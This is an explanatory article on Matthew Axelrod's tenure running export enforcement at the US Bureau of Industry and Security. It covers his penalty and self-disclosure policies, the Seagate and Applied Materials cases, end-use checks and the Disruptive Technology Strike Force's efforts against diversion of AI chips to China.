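# Matthew Axelrod on enforcing export controls against AI chip diversion

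## Who is Matthew Axelrod, and what was his office able to do?

Matthew S. Axelrod is an American lawyer who ran export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from December 2021 to January 2025. BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. In October 2022, BIS began to restrict the sale to China of the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI). Axelrod's office was responsible for catching people who sent them there anyway, often by diversion, which means declaring one user or country and delivering to another.

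He came to the job as a prosecutor with no background in trade law. After Yale Law School and two federal clerkships, he joined the Justice Department in Miami in 2003. There he conducted nineteen felony jury trials and prosecuted two founders of the Cali Cartel, the Colombian drug organisation, according to his profile at the law firm Gibson Dunn. After six years he moved to the department's headquarters. From 2015 to 2017 he was Principal Associate Deputy Attorney General and helped oversee a workforce of 113,000, according to *Matthew S. Axelrod*, his official biography from the Bureau of Industry and Security. He then spent about four years defending companies at an international law firm, returned to the Justice Department on the day of President Biden's inauguration in 2021, and went on loan to the White House Counsel's Office. He was still there when Biden announced his nomination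 on 18 August 2021, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted at the time.

The Senate confirmed him unanimously on 18 December, and he started ten days later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Confirms Export Enforcement Nominee* (2021) described him as the first Senate-confirmed holder of the post in more than five years.

He left government in January 2025 and the next month became a partner at Gibson Dunn, which announced the move in *Former Commerce Department Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, Matthew Axelrod* (2025). He co-chairs the firm's Sanctions and Export Enforcement practice. The work includes advising companies on whether to report their own violations and defending them in government investigations, so any comments he has made about enforcement since joining the firm come from a lawyer who represents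 companies subject to it.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Under the Department of Commerce's *DOO 10-16* (2022), the order that sets out the bureau's structure, an under secretary heads BIS, with two assistant secretaries below. The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, Thea Kendler in Axelrod's time, wrote the controls and ran the licensing. Axelrod, as Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, dealt with people who broke them. He did not choose which chips to restrict or which licences to grant, so complaints that BIS set its thresholds too high or too low mostly concern Export Administration.

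His half of the Bureau of Industry and Security had three offices, according to the bureau's *Enforcement leadership* page. The Office of Export Enforcement employed the special agents who investigate cases. The Office of Enforcement Analysis analyzed public and classified information, partly to help the licensing side judge applications. The Office of Antiboycott Compliance enforced separate rules that stop Americans from joining foreign boycotts the US government does not support.

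Both halves of BIS worked on the Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports of specified items require a licence. Axelrod's staff could nominate a company, but Commerce and three other agencies decided together whether to list it. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Event Recap* (2022) transcribes an interview from his seventh week, in which Axelrod said the standard was reason to believe that a company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the process can be quick if the agencies agree. Axelrod called the list "essentially a blacklist", but added that some applicants overcome BIS's presumption that it will refuse the licence.

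BIS also keeps an Unverified List of foreign parties whose legitimacy it has been unable to confirm through an end-use check. In these checks, US officials visit to see whether an exported item is where the exporter declared and is being used for the declared purpose. The list serves as a warning to exporters, who can still sell to these parties but must look into them more carefully first. A company can be listed without having done anything wrong. In February 2022, BIS added 33 Chinese companies because the Chinese government had stopped scheduling the visits, and Axelrod said the companies could be removed once the checks took place and found no problems.

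### Powers under the 2018 Act

Most of the office's powers came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its investigative powers, set out in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, resemble those of a police agency. Agents may demand company records, compel testimony by subpoena, search and seize goods they believe someone is about to export illegally, carry firearms and make arrests. They may also set up and run businesses for undercover work. The same section authorises inspections before BIS grants a licence and after goods ship, which is the legal basis for end-use checks.

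The outcome of an investigation depends largely on what the government can show about the offender's state of mind. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* reserves criminal punishment for people who act "willfully". BIS cannot prosecute them itself and has to bring in the Justice Department. A conviction carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and the offender forfeits the proceeds.

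BIS can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness, and it does so in-house, after giving notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The Act set the maximum for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Adjustments for inflation had raised the fixed figure to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. That figure matters for cheap components but rarely for AI servers, because a single server order can run to tens of millions of dollars and the maximum penalty is double that.

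Another tool is the denial order, which bars a party from taking part in exports subject to US rules and bars other businesses from joining in those transactions with it. Axelrod could issue a temporary denial order on his own authority, without first hearing from the company, to stop a violation that was under way or about to happen. These orders last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew them. After a criminal conviction, the Commerce Department can deny export privileges for up to ten years, which may well hurt a firm that depends on exports more than a fine would.

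### What counted as a violation

Axelrod used AI hardware to explain dual-use goods before the chip controls existed. In the February 2022 interview, he held up a board carrying graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on. He said the same product could make a child's Xbox game look lifelike or power the surveillance tools that the Chinese government uses against the Uyghurs. He had to find a way to allow sales for the first use while stopping sales for the second.

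In October 2022 BIS addressed part of this problem by controlling chips based on their performance. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes what followed. The new rule covered the A100 and H100, the leading AI chips of the American designer Nvidia. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, which stayed under the limit by exchanging data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by basing its controls on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its computing power per unit of area. The new criteria covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20.

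An exporter could ship H800s to a Chinese customer without a licence in the summer of 2023 but needed one by the end of the year. To show a violation, an investigator therefore has to establish the chip model and the date of shipment. The rules have kept changing since Axelrod left. In 2025 the Trump administration first required a licence for the H20, then in August approved its sale to China in return for 15% of the proceeds.

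Many of these chips are made in Taiwan, but ordinary export controls mostly cover goods of US origin. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain foreign-made items that depend on US technology or equipment. Under this rule, a chip made abroad on a machine containing American technology can need the same licence as one shipped from California. BIS expanded the rule in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei and has widened it several times since.

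Throughout Axelrod's term, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent time on one in a data centre in another country, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS did not narrow this exemption until 16 November 2026, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Enforcing the chip controls during his tenure therefore meant tracking physical goods.

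### One shipment, step by step

To see where each of these powers would apply, suppose that in early 2024 a dealer in California buys $30 million of servers containing H100 chips. The real customer is in Shenzhen, China, but on paper the dealer sells to a trading company in a third country that the servers can be shipped to without a licence.

A direct sale to Shenzhen would need a licence. The dealer would have to apply to Kendler's side of BIS, Axelrod's analysts might look into the customer, and BIS would very probably refuse. By naming the trading company as the buyer, the dealer avoids applying, so nobody at BIS has a reason to examine the sale in advance.

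The export paperwork falsely names the trading company as the final user. The dealer knows this is untrue and breaks the law by filing it, even if the servers never leave the port. The Act separately forbids false statements on export documents and any transaction meant to evade the rules. A freight forwarder who moves the servers or a lender who finances the deal also commits a violation if they know what is going on. If they don't know, they are probably safe, and many of the arguments in such cases are about "knowledge". Agents could seize the servers at this point, but only if something had made them suspicious, such as a tip from the manufacturer.

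A US export control officer stationed abroad may ask to visit the trading company for an end-use check. BIS has far too few officers to visit every buyer, so the visit may never happen. When it does, it can work well. Axelrod described a check in Hong Kong on night-vision cameras supposedly bound for a NATO country in Europe. The Hong Kong company had never heard of the deal, and the supposed employee who had signed the end-use certificate did not work there. BIS concluded that someone had meant to send the cameras on to mainland China. Servers are harder to check, because a visit establishes only where they are that day, and the trading company can still ship them elsewhere afterward.

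The second export, when the trading company sends the servers on to Shenzhen, is a separate violation, because US controls follow the goods and cover re-export from one foreign country to another. American agents have no power of arrest in the trading company's country and depend on the local government. Without that government's help, Axelrod could still issue a temporary denial order against the trading company or nominate it for the Entity List. Either would hurt an established business, but if the company existed only to handle this one order, the people behind it could register another.

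*The penalty.* The dealer faces prison and forfeiture if prosecutors can prove that he or she acted wilfully. Otherwise, BIS can still bring a civil case, with a maximum penalty of $60 million if it treats the sale as one violation. No penalty would recover the servers, which are in Shenzhen.

The sums are realistic. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

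### The three Ps

Axelrod had a view of how to use these powers before he held them. In his *Opening Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2021), delivered to the Senate Banking Committee that October, he recalled that his law firm's clients in Europe, Asia and Africa all wanted to hear about American enforcement, because that was what they feared. He concluded that the government should impose significant penalties on violators and also give companies reasons to comply, so that fewer violations occurred in the first place.

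On his first day at Commerce, Axelrod gave his staff a slogan, the "three Ps": prioritized enforcement, profile and partnerships. He explained his reasoning three years later in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (2024). The United States had made more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021 and he had about 150 agents, so there was "no possible way we can protect U.S. technology through investigation alone".

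Axelrod had so few agents that opening one case meant leaving another alone, so he prioritized enforcement involving the technologies and users that mattered most for national security. In 2022 he put China first. He also used partnerships to draw on staff and information from the FBI, allied governments, universities, and exporters. The best-known result was the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which his office ran jointly with the Justice Department.

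Profile is the least obvious of the three. Axelrod gave eighteen formal speeches in three years, and he argued that publicity was itself a tool of enforcement. A company that has read about a large fine, such as the $300 million that BIS imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023, has a reason to spend money on checking its customers. Those checks mattered to him because they take place before the goods leave. By the time his agents had a violation to pursue, he said, the technology had typically already gone where it should not.

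In the Shenzhen case, this would have to influence the honest firms around the dealer: the manufacturer that sold the servers, the forwarder, and the bank. It probably wouldn't influence the dealer, who has already decided to lie and is betting on not getting caught. The honest firms see the order before any agent does and could ask why a little-known trading company needs $30 million worth of AI hardware. Some of the advice Axelrod gave such firms seems better suited to careless customers than to criminal ones. In 2022 he suggested that exporters ask foreign buyers to promise in the contract to obey US export law, and treat a refusal as a red flag, but a trading company set up to smuggle servers would sign.

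## How did he use penalties to make companies police their own exports?

Axelrod thought BIS's civil fines were too small to change how companies behaved. In October 2022, he told an audience that he would read the facts of an old case, find them alarming, and then see that it had ended in "like a $50,000 fine", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Hoping New Enforcement Policies Clear Case Backlog, Official Says* (2022).

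Axelrod announced a review of BIS enforcement on 24 February 2022, in the interview that Silverado Policy Accelerator transcribed. BIS tied its fines to the value of the sale, which he thought could understate the harm, since a missile may depend on a cheap part. He questioned settlements in which a company paid without admitting anything, and asked whether BIS should still forgo its own action when the Justice Department prosecuted the same conduct. He also wanted BIS to sort voluntary self-disclosures, companies' reports of their own possible violations, more quickly. BIS had received 400 the year before, and only three had led to a civil sanction.

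That May, Axelrod (2022) warned in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Axelrod Delivers Remarks* that a company might risk a small fine, which it might never have to pay, rather than accept the certain cost of a compliance department and of the sales it would have to turn down. He also argued that light penalties from BIS would be unfair to companies that obeyed the rules, because they would lose business to violators.

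### Public charges and admitted facts

The first change came on 2 June 2022, when BIS began publishing its charging letters as soon as they were filed. These letters set out the alleged violations in a civil case, and BIS had previously kept them private until the case was over, often years later. In a speech reproduced in BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Announces Changes to Administrative Enforcement Program* (2022), Axelrod said that secrecy had given accused companies little reason to settle quickly and had left other exporters unaware of what BIS was pursuing. In the first public letter, four days later, BIS accused the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich of illegally exporting two aircraft worth an estimated $400 million.

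BIS could still send a company a private draft first and negotiate over it, so the biggest corporate cases could stay secret until they settled. When the disk-drive maker Seagate received such a draft, the public learned of it in October 2022 only because Seagate told investors. Export Compliance Daily reported that a Commerce spokesperson would not confirm it.

Axelrod announced four more changes in a memo to his staff on 30 June 2022. He told them to classify more of the serious cases as "egregious", a category in BIS's guidelines that allows larger fines, and to apply the factors that raise a fine as consistently as the ones that lower it.

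He also ended "no admit, no deny" settlements. A company that settles pays less than it might after a hearing. In return, Axelrod wanted it to admit the facts, so that other exporters could read what it had done and check whether they were doing the same. When he floated the idea in May, the law firm Reed Smith had pointed out that companies that have to admit wrongdoing may be less willing to settle, and that contested cases take up more of an agency's time.

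For less serious cases, he instead offered settlements with no fine. The company would admit the conduct and accept training and other compliance requirements. BIS would impose a denial order but suspend it as long as the company met those requirements. He did this partly to clear a backlog. He did not want his lawyers to spend months arguing over whether a fine should be $40,000 or $30,000.

The last change created two tracks for self-disclosures. BIS would close minor or technical ones within 60 days of the final submission, with a warning letter or no action. Potentially serious ones would get an agent and a Commerce Department lawyer, and the worst would also get a Justice Department lawyer. Axelrod warned companies that reporting to BIS earned them no credit under the Justice Department's disclosure programme unless they reported to that department too.

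### Report it or keep quiet

Under the 2022 policy, reporting a serious violation counted in a company's favour, but failing to report one did not count against it, according to the law firm Dechert's *A New Risk Calculus* (2023). Axelrod changed this in a second memo on 18 April 2023. If a company knew of a significant possible violation and deliberately kept it from BIS, that would now increase the penalty. Paul, Weiss' *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* (2023) quotes him contrasting a "sharply reduced" penalty for those who came forward with a "sharply increased" one for those who chose not to.

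Suppose an exporter discovers that one of its sales offices sold $10 million of restricted equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS can fine it at most twice the value, or $20 million. Its lawyers expect a fine of $4 million if it reports the sale and $10 million if it stays silent and BIS finds out. (These two figures are invented.) Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 40%. If the April 2023 memo raises the fine for silence to $16 million, that threshold falls to 25%. Even at the legal maximum it would be 20%, so a company confident that nobody will find out could still save money by keeping quiet.

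A company that hides a violation risks a criminal investigation and a denial order as well as a fine. Paul, Weiss noted that such a company may later have to defend both its silence and the original sale. But a company that reports a violation has to pay for an internal investigation and give BIS the evidence against it, in a case BIS might never have opened.

The April 2023 memo also made discovery more likely by rewarding companies that reported each other. Axelrod told a House subcommittee that if a company's tip led to enforcement action against someone else, BIS would count it as "extraordinary cooperation" and reduce the penalty in any later case against that company, even an unrelated one (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). This could be useful with AI hardware, because a server maker that turns down a suspicious order may well hear that a rival has accepted it. However, Paul,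 Weiss pointed out that the memo did not specify how much the credit was worth or how long it would last. The credit is also of little use to a company that expects never to break the rules. A separate Treasury programme could pay whistleblowers, but only if the tip also concerned sanctions or money laundering.

The policy on silence also has a gap. It applies to companies that know of a violation and decide not to report it, so it doesn't cover a company that missed a violation because it never checked its past sales. Axelrod presumably relied on the larger fines to address this, since they were meant to make careful checking worth the money.

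In January 2024 he issued a third memo to resolve minor disclosures even faster. On 16 September 2024 BIS wrote all three memos into the Export Administration Regulations, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) explains. The policies now had the force of law, in the words of Steptoe's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* (2024), whereas a later assistant secretary could have withdrawn a memo by issuing another. The same rule changed how BIS calculates the starting figure for a fine and gave its officials more discretion. The penalty guidelines had not been updated since 2016, according to Thompson Hine (2024). BIS also appointed its first Chief of Corporate Enforcement, Raj Parekh, to advance large corporate cases.

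### Did more companies come forward?

Axelrod said in a December 2024 speech that significant disclosures had risen by nearly 70% between the 18 months before "the policy announcement" and the 18 months after it. He credited the new disclosure policy and his office's higher profile. He didn't say which announcement he meant, but the April 2023 memo fits, because the 18 months after it ended in October 2024, shortly before the speech.

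The figure is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the policy caused the rise. He gave a percentage but not the number of disclosures, and he did not explain how BIS decided which were significant. The rules also expanded greatly over these years. BIS issued twelve rules against Russia between February and June 2022 and the chip controls that October. Companies had more rules to break, and they often take months to discover that they have broken one, so disclosures would probably have risen after April 2023 under the old policy as well. The case for the policy would be much stronger if companies were reporting a larger share of the serious violations BIS learned about. Checking this would require the number BIS found on its own in the same two periods.

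### Seagate

The day after the April 2023 memo, Axelrod signed an order imposing on Seagate the largest standalone civil penalty in BIS's history. Seagate had openly sold hard disk drives, not AI chips, to a well-known customer. The account below comes mainly from BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, whose facts Seagate admitted.

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. On 17 August 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover more of the foreign-made goods that Huawei bought. A seller now needed a licence if it knew a listed Huawei company was party to the deal and if the goods came from a plant where a major piece of equipment was the product of certain American technology.

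Only three companies in the world could make hard drives. Two said publicly that they had stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate, the third, continued. At a conference in September 2020, its chief financial officer said there did not seem to be "any particular restriction" on the company's sales to Huawei. Seagate had applied the rule only to the last stage of its manufacturing, but BIS held that every stage counted. Seagate's plants used a laser system to inspect disks for defects and other machines to deposit and etch thin films, and all of this equipment derived from controlled American technology.

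Seagate soon became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives. A Huawei executive put the year's business at more than $600 million, up from less than $400 million in 2019. In January 2021 a supplier notified Seagate in writing that the new restrictions applied to its equipment, but Seagate kept shipping. Between January and September of that year, Seagate approved more than $1 billion in temporary credit for Huawei, including $350 million granted within minutes of the request. By the time the sales stopped in late September 2021, it had shipped 7,420,496 drives worth about $1.1 billion, which BIS counted as 429 violations.

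In October 2022 Seagate still maintained that its drives were not subject to the rules. Six months later it settled and admitted the conduct, so ending "no admit, no deny" settlements did not stop BIS from settling its biggest case. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in twenty quarterly instalments of $15 million, the last due in July 2028. If it missed one, the rest could fall due at once. It also had to complete three audits of its export compliance, one by an outside consultant. BIS imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it, so Seagate could keep exporting as long as it paid and completed the audits.

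BIS (2023) estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the drives, so Seagate lost money by selling them. The fine was still only about 27% of the value of the sales and about 14% of the $2.2 billion that the law allowed.

The Seagate case was relevant to AI chip makers because similar rules applied to many chips made abroad. To clear a product, a chip company had to trace the tools used throughout production, including those used only for inspection, and not just check where the product was finally packaged or tested. The government did not have to prove that Seagate meant to break the law. The case also showed the risk of ignoring warnings, since Paul, Weiss thought that the supplier's notice and the rivals' public withdrawal had both probably increased the fine.

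### The larger fines he predicted

Axelrod told an audience at New York University in January 2024 that he regarded Seagate's $300 million penalty as a "down payment". Reuters' *Higher penalties coming for export control violations* quotes him as saying that some penalties would have to "get everyone's attention" and that BIS was "on the cusp of that". His model was the 2008 case against Siemens, the German engineering company, which paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities over bribes to foreign officials. He believed the case had made companies take anti-bribery law seriously.

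Nothing on that scale followed while he was in office. Apart from Seagate's, the largest civil penalty he mentioned in his December 2024 speech was just under $6 million. In February 2025, a month after leaving, he gave an interview carried by Air Freight News' *Big fines coming for companies with export violations, says ex-Commerce official* (2025). He said he had hoped that some major investigations would end in 2024, but it now looked like 2025, and he expected the Trump administration to enforce the controls aggressively. He would not name the companies, but the article pointed to two open investigations, into the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems and the chipmaking equipment manufacturer Applied Materials.

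Both companies settled. In July 2025, BIS fined Cadence $95 million for sending design tools and technology to Chinese organisations on the Entity List (BIS, 2025). Cadence also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case over at least 59 exports and paid the two agencies more than $140.6 million in total (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, 2025). It received only a 20% reduction for cooperation because it had not cooperated fully (GRC Report, *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*). Axelrod had been considering this kind of joint outcome in February 2022, when he asked whether BIS should bring its own case alongside a prosecution.

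Applied Materials settled in February 2026 for about $252 million. It had sent ion implanters, which are chipmaking machines, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese customer on the Entity List without a licence. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) names the customer as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and counts 56 shipments. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and the fine was twice that, which BIS (2026) noted is the most the law allows. Applied Materials (2026) blamed a "misunderstanding" of the rules and said the Justice Department had closed its own investigation without action.

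Axelrod was right that large fines were coming, though the second arrived about six weeks after the end of 2025. The forecast wasn't difficult for him, because he had run the office investigating these companies until a month earlier, and Cadence had begun discussing a settlement with the government while he was still there. His January 2024 prediction was less accurate. If Seagate's fine was a down payment, the later fines should have been bigger, and neither was. Relative to the sales involved, however, Applied Materials paid about seven times as much as Seagate.

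### A cost of doing business?

A large company can absorb fines like these and may come to treat them as one more expense. Axelrod argued in his December 2024 speech that companies could no longer do so, because violations now presented "enterprise risk", a danger to the company as a whole.

Of the two fines for which BIS published the value of the sales, Applied Materials' supports his argument more than Seagate's. Seagate paid a little over twice its profit. A company that expected a fine at that rate, and thought it had a one-in-three chance of getting caught, would still profit on average from illegal sales. Applied Materials paid twice the price of the goods. At that rate, a seller with a 30% profit margin would expect to gain nothing once the chance of getting caught reached 15%.

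Neither fine put the company's survival at risk. Seagate's comes to $60 million a year for five years. A denial order could do far more damage, but BIS suspended the orders against both Seagate and Applied Materials. It would probably hesitate to activate them, since cutting off one of only three hard-drive makers would also hurt the many American companies that buy from it. The threat of punishment may feel more real to individual managers. BIS announced that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the Applied Materials shipments no longer worked at the company.

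It is too early to tell from these cases whether Axelrod's policies changed what companies do. Cadence's illegal exports ended in September 2020 and Seagate's a year later, both before he took office. Applied Materials made its last shipment in July 2022, within weeks of his first memo. A much better test would be a company that decided to ship to a listed Chinese buyer after April 2023, knowing what Seagate had paid and that not disclosing a violation could now increase its penalty.

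## How did he try to detect and prosecute the diversion of chips to China?

Larger fines gave honest companies a reason to check their customers but did little to help Axelrod find customers who lied. To find them, he relied mostly on inspections abroad and the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which his office ran with the Justice Department.

In May 2024 Axelrod told semiconductor companies in Los Angeles that "no technology is a higher priority for us than semiconductors". He said the United States strictly controlled China's access to the most advanced chips because the Chinese government could use them to modernize its military and enable human rights abuses. He did not mention AI by name, although those controls mainly covered chips used for it.

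Much of the speech concerned Russian missiles and drones, which rely heavily on Western chips. In 2023 Axelrod had visited a laboratory in Kyiv where Ukrainian specialists examine downed ones. The chips are mostly ordinary components, and investigators can trace them in ways that don't work for AI chips. A part recovered from a missile can point to its manufacturer. Customs data also showed which foreign companies were still shipping electronics to Russia. BIS sent American manufacturers and distributors a list of more than 600 such companies and asked them to stop supplying those on it. Investigators don't recover smuggled AI servers from Chinese data centres for examination, and in Los Angeles Axelrod described no similar list of companies supplying China.

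### Sixty days to arrange a visit

US officials need the Chinese government to schedule any end-use check in China. Before October 2022 it had not allowed one for more than two years, Axelrod told a House subcommittee in December 2023. On 7 October 2022, the day BIS issued the first AI chip controls, he set deadlines in a memo. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the steps:

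- Day 0: BIS requests an end-use check.
- Day 60: if the foreign government has prevented the check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
- Day 120: if another 60 days have passed since that listing without a check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

A listing can come no earlier than day 120, because officials also need time to approve it. Axelrod allowed for extensions in "rare" cases, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). The 31 additions were all Chinese. The best known, YMTC, makes memory chips, and members of Congress had wanted it on the Entity List for months.

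The policy punishes companies for something their government does. BIS acknowledged in the accompanying rule that a company might be listed because of circumstances "outside of its own control". Akin Gump pointed out that BIS had not explained which of the 31 companies were listed because of their government, so a company could not tell whether its second 60 days had begun. Axelrod was betting that Beijing would rather admit inspectors than let Chinese firms lose their American suppliers.

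Beijing did let Axelrod's officers in. In December 2022 BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after successful checks, as he told a conference in Toronto the next month. The officers completed more than 130 checks in China in fiscal year 2023, a record. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. According to LexBlog, they were the first it added under the new rule.

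Axelrod told Congress that the policy "led directly" to better cooperation. It probably helped, but may not have been the only cause. BIS took nine Chinese companies off the Unverified List on the day of the memo because it had verified them. BIS had added seven of them only that February, so some cooperation seems to have come before the threat. Axelrod praised China's help again in September 2024. The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* dates the improvement from the end of China's Covid lockdowns, about two months after the memo.

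The Russian result suggests that the threat works only on a country that still has substantial access to American technology. The United States had already cut off much of Russia's access, so nine more listings did Russia little further harm.

### What an inspector can see

The checks in China did little to directly address AI chip smuggling. Inspectors visit companies that appear in export records as buyers or users of American goods. A Chinese data centre running smuggled H100s would not appear in those records, so BIS would have no reason to request a visit. In the Shenzhen example, inspectors would need to visit the trading company's warehouse in the third country.

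By December 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine locations abroad, according to Axelrod, and it also flew in teams from the United States. In his 2023 testimony he reported more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries in a year, the most BIS had ever done. That is about one check for every 21,000 dual-use exports, based on the 2021 total of 32 million. He did not say how many checks uncovered a problem, so the figures are a better measure of how much access BIS had than of how much diversion occurred.

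An inspector who visits the right warehouse, counts the boxes and reads the labels might still miss a diversion. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say that after the real servers had gone to China, two men prepared for a Commerce Department inspection by stocking a rented warehouse with non-working replicas and using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them.

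BIS officers could identify a replica server by switching it on, but they would have to return to find out whether real servers had been moved after a visit. Axelrod's deadlines pressured governments to allow a requested check, but did not require his officers to make a second one.

### Bank reports and licence applications

A smuggler who buys $30 million worth of servers has to move the money, and banks report suspicious payments to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS gave banks a key term to mark reports about Russian evasion of export controls. In November 2023, they added one for evasion anywhere in the world, which banks could use to flag payments connected with China.

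The banks' reports were unusually useful at first. Axelrod said in May 2023 that his office had acted on one in three, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says*. The share was nearly 20% of more than 500 reports by that December, and about 11% (160 of 1,400) a year later. He may have counted differently each time, but the share appears to have fallen as banks sent more reports, and he had only about 40 analysts to read them. He did not say how many concerned China or chips.

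In October 2024 BIS also began using a system, built with the National Security Agency, that compares the foreign parties in licence applications with intelligence records. Staff had been checking about 800 applications a year by hand, and the new system could cover all 40,000. In its first two months it screened more than 7,300 and flagged over 420 for closer review. The system helps when a doubtful buyer's supplier applies for a licence, but it would miss the dealer in the Shenzhen example, who never applies.

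### How the Strike Force worked

The Justice and Commerce Departments launched the Strike Force on 16 February 2023, though Axelrod's December 2024 speech mistakenly puts the launch in February 2022. Axelrod led it jointly with Matthew Olsen, who headed the Justice Department's National Security Division. The Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* lists AI and supercomputing among the technologies that worried the two departments.

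Agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked with the FBI and with Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates cross-border crime. The Pentagon's Defense Criminal Investigative Service joined in February 2024, according to BIS's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* (2024). The investigators worked in local cells, each with a federal prosecutor. There were 14 cells at first and 17 by the end of 2024.

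Having a prosecutor in the cell mattered because federal prosecutors have many other cases to choose from. Axelrod said that the Strike Force sent them a "strong demand signal" and helped make export cases a top priority. A shared team of analysts in Washington supported the cells, which could draw on public, proprietary and classified information. Olsen said in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks* that the analysts also looked for gaps in enforcement.

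An early case in Arizona shows why Axelrod wanted to use civil and criminal powers together. Prosecutors accused two Russian nationals living in Florida of lying to American suppliers to obtain aircraft parts for Russian airlines, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases*. On the morning prosecutors announced the charges, Axelrod signed a temporary denial order against the two men, their company, the Russian airline Smartavia and a freight forwarder in the Maldives. American agents could arrest the men in Arizona but had no such power over the airline or the forwarder. The order made it illegal to supply either one with American parts. Both men later pleaded guilty, and one received a 70-month sentence.

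### Which cases it brought

The Strike Force announced its first five cases in May 2023. By May 2024 it had brought 16 indictments against 26 defendants, and by that December it had brought charges in 25 cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review* (2025) gives 26 cases as the last count of Axelrod's tenure.

Axelrod said the 25 cases were a 50% increase on the previous two years. Prosecutors would probably have brought some of them without the Strike Force. He acknowledged in May 2023 that the government had been working on the first five long before it existed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had also led to many new export restrictions, so there were more violations to charge.

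The Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) lists the first 14 cases:

| Destination | Cases | What the defendants allegedly sent, sought or stole |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | Semiconductors and other electronics (five cases); aircraft parts; components for quantum cryptography and nuclear weapons testing |
| China | 4 | Missile-detection files; manufacturing software; Apple's source code for autonomous systems; accelerometers for aerospace and military use |
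| Iran | 3 | Parts for drones and ballistic missiles; graphite for weapons; aerospace and firefighting technology |

None of the 14 cases involved smuggling advanced AI chips. The semiconductor cases were about Russia, and three of the four China cases accused former employees of stealing their companies' files. That is a different crime from illegally exporting hardware, and it leaves different evidence. A company can search its own computer logs for a departing engineer's downloads, as Apple did, but a chip manufacturer has no record of what a customer's customer does with a server.

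The pattern continued in later cases, including some announced by September 2024 that involved laser welding machines for Russia and aircraft parts for Iran (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In September 2025, the New York Law Journal's *In the ‘Strike Zone’* reviewed the Strike Force's record and reported that Russia was the destination in more than half the cases.

Axelrod reviewed his three years in office in the December 2024 speech, more than two years after the chip controls began. He did not mention any prosecution for smuggling AI chips either, although that was the crime the controls were most likely to produce. The closest criminal cases were an arrest over an alleged plan to steal AI trade secrets from Google and a guilty plea for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment. BIS had also fined a New York company half a million dollars for shipping semiconductor materials to a Chinese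 company on the Entity List.

He used the Entity List against Chinese AI work. The Strike Force nominated more than 20 parties to the list for their part in China's AI and quantum programmes. But listing works best against organisations that buy under their own names.

To counter smugglers who replace one shell company with another, his office also put 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey on the Entity List. The addresses housed hundreds of shell companies that had diverted more than $130 million in goods to Russia. A new company at one of those addresses would face the same restrictions from its first day. Smugglers can still rent an office somewhere else, and Axelrod reported using this method only against Russian supply networks.

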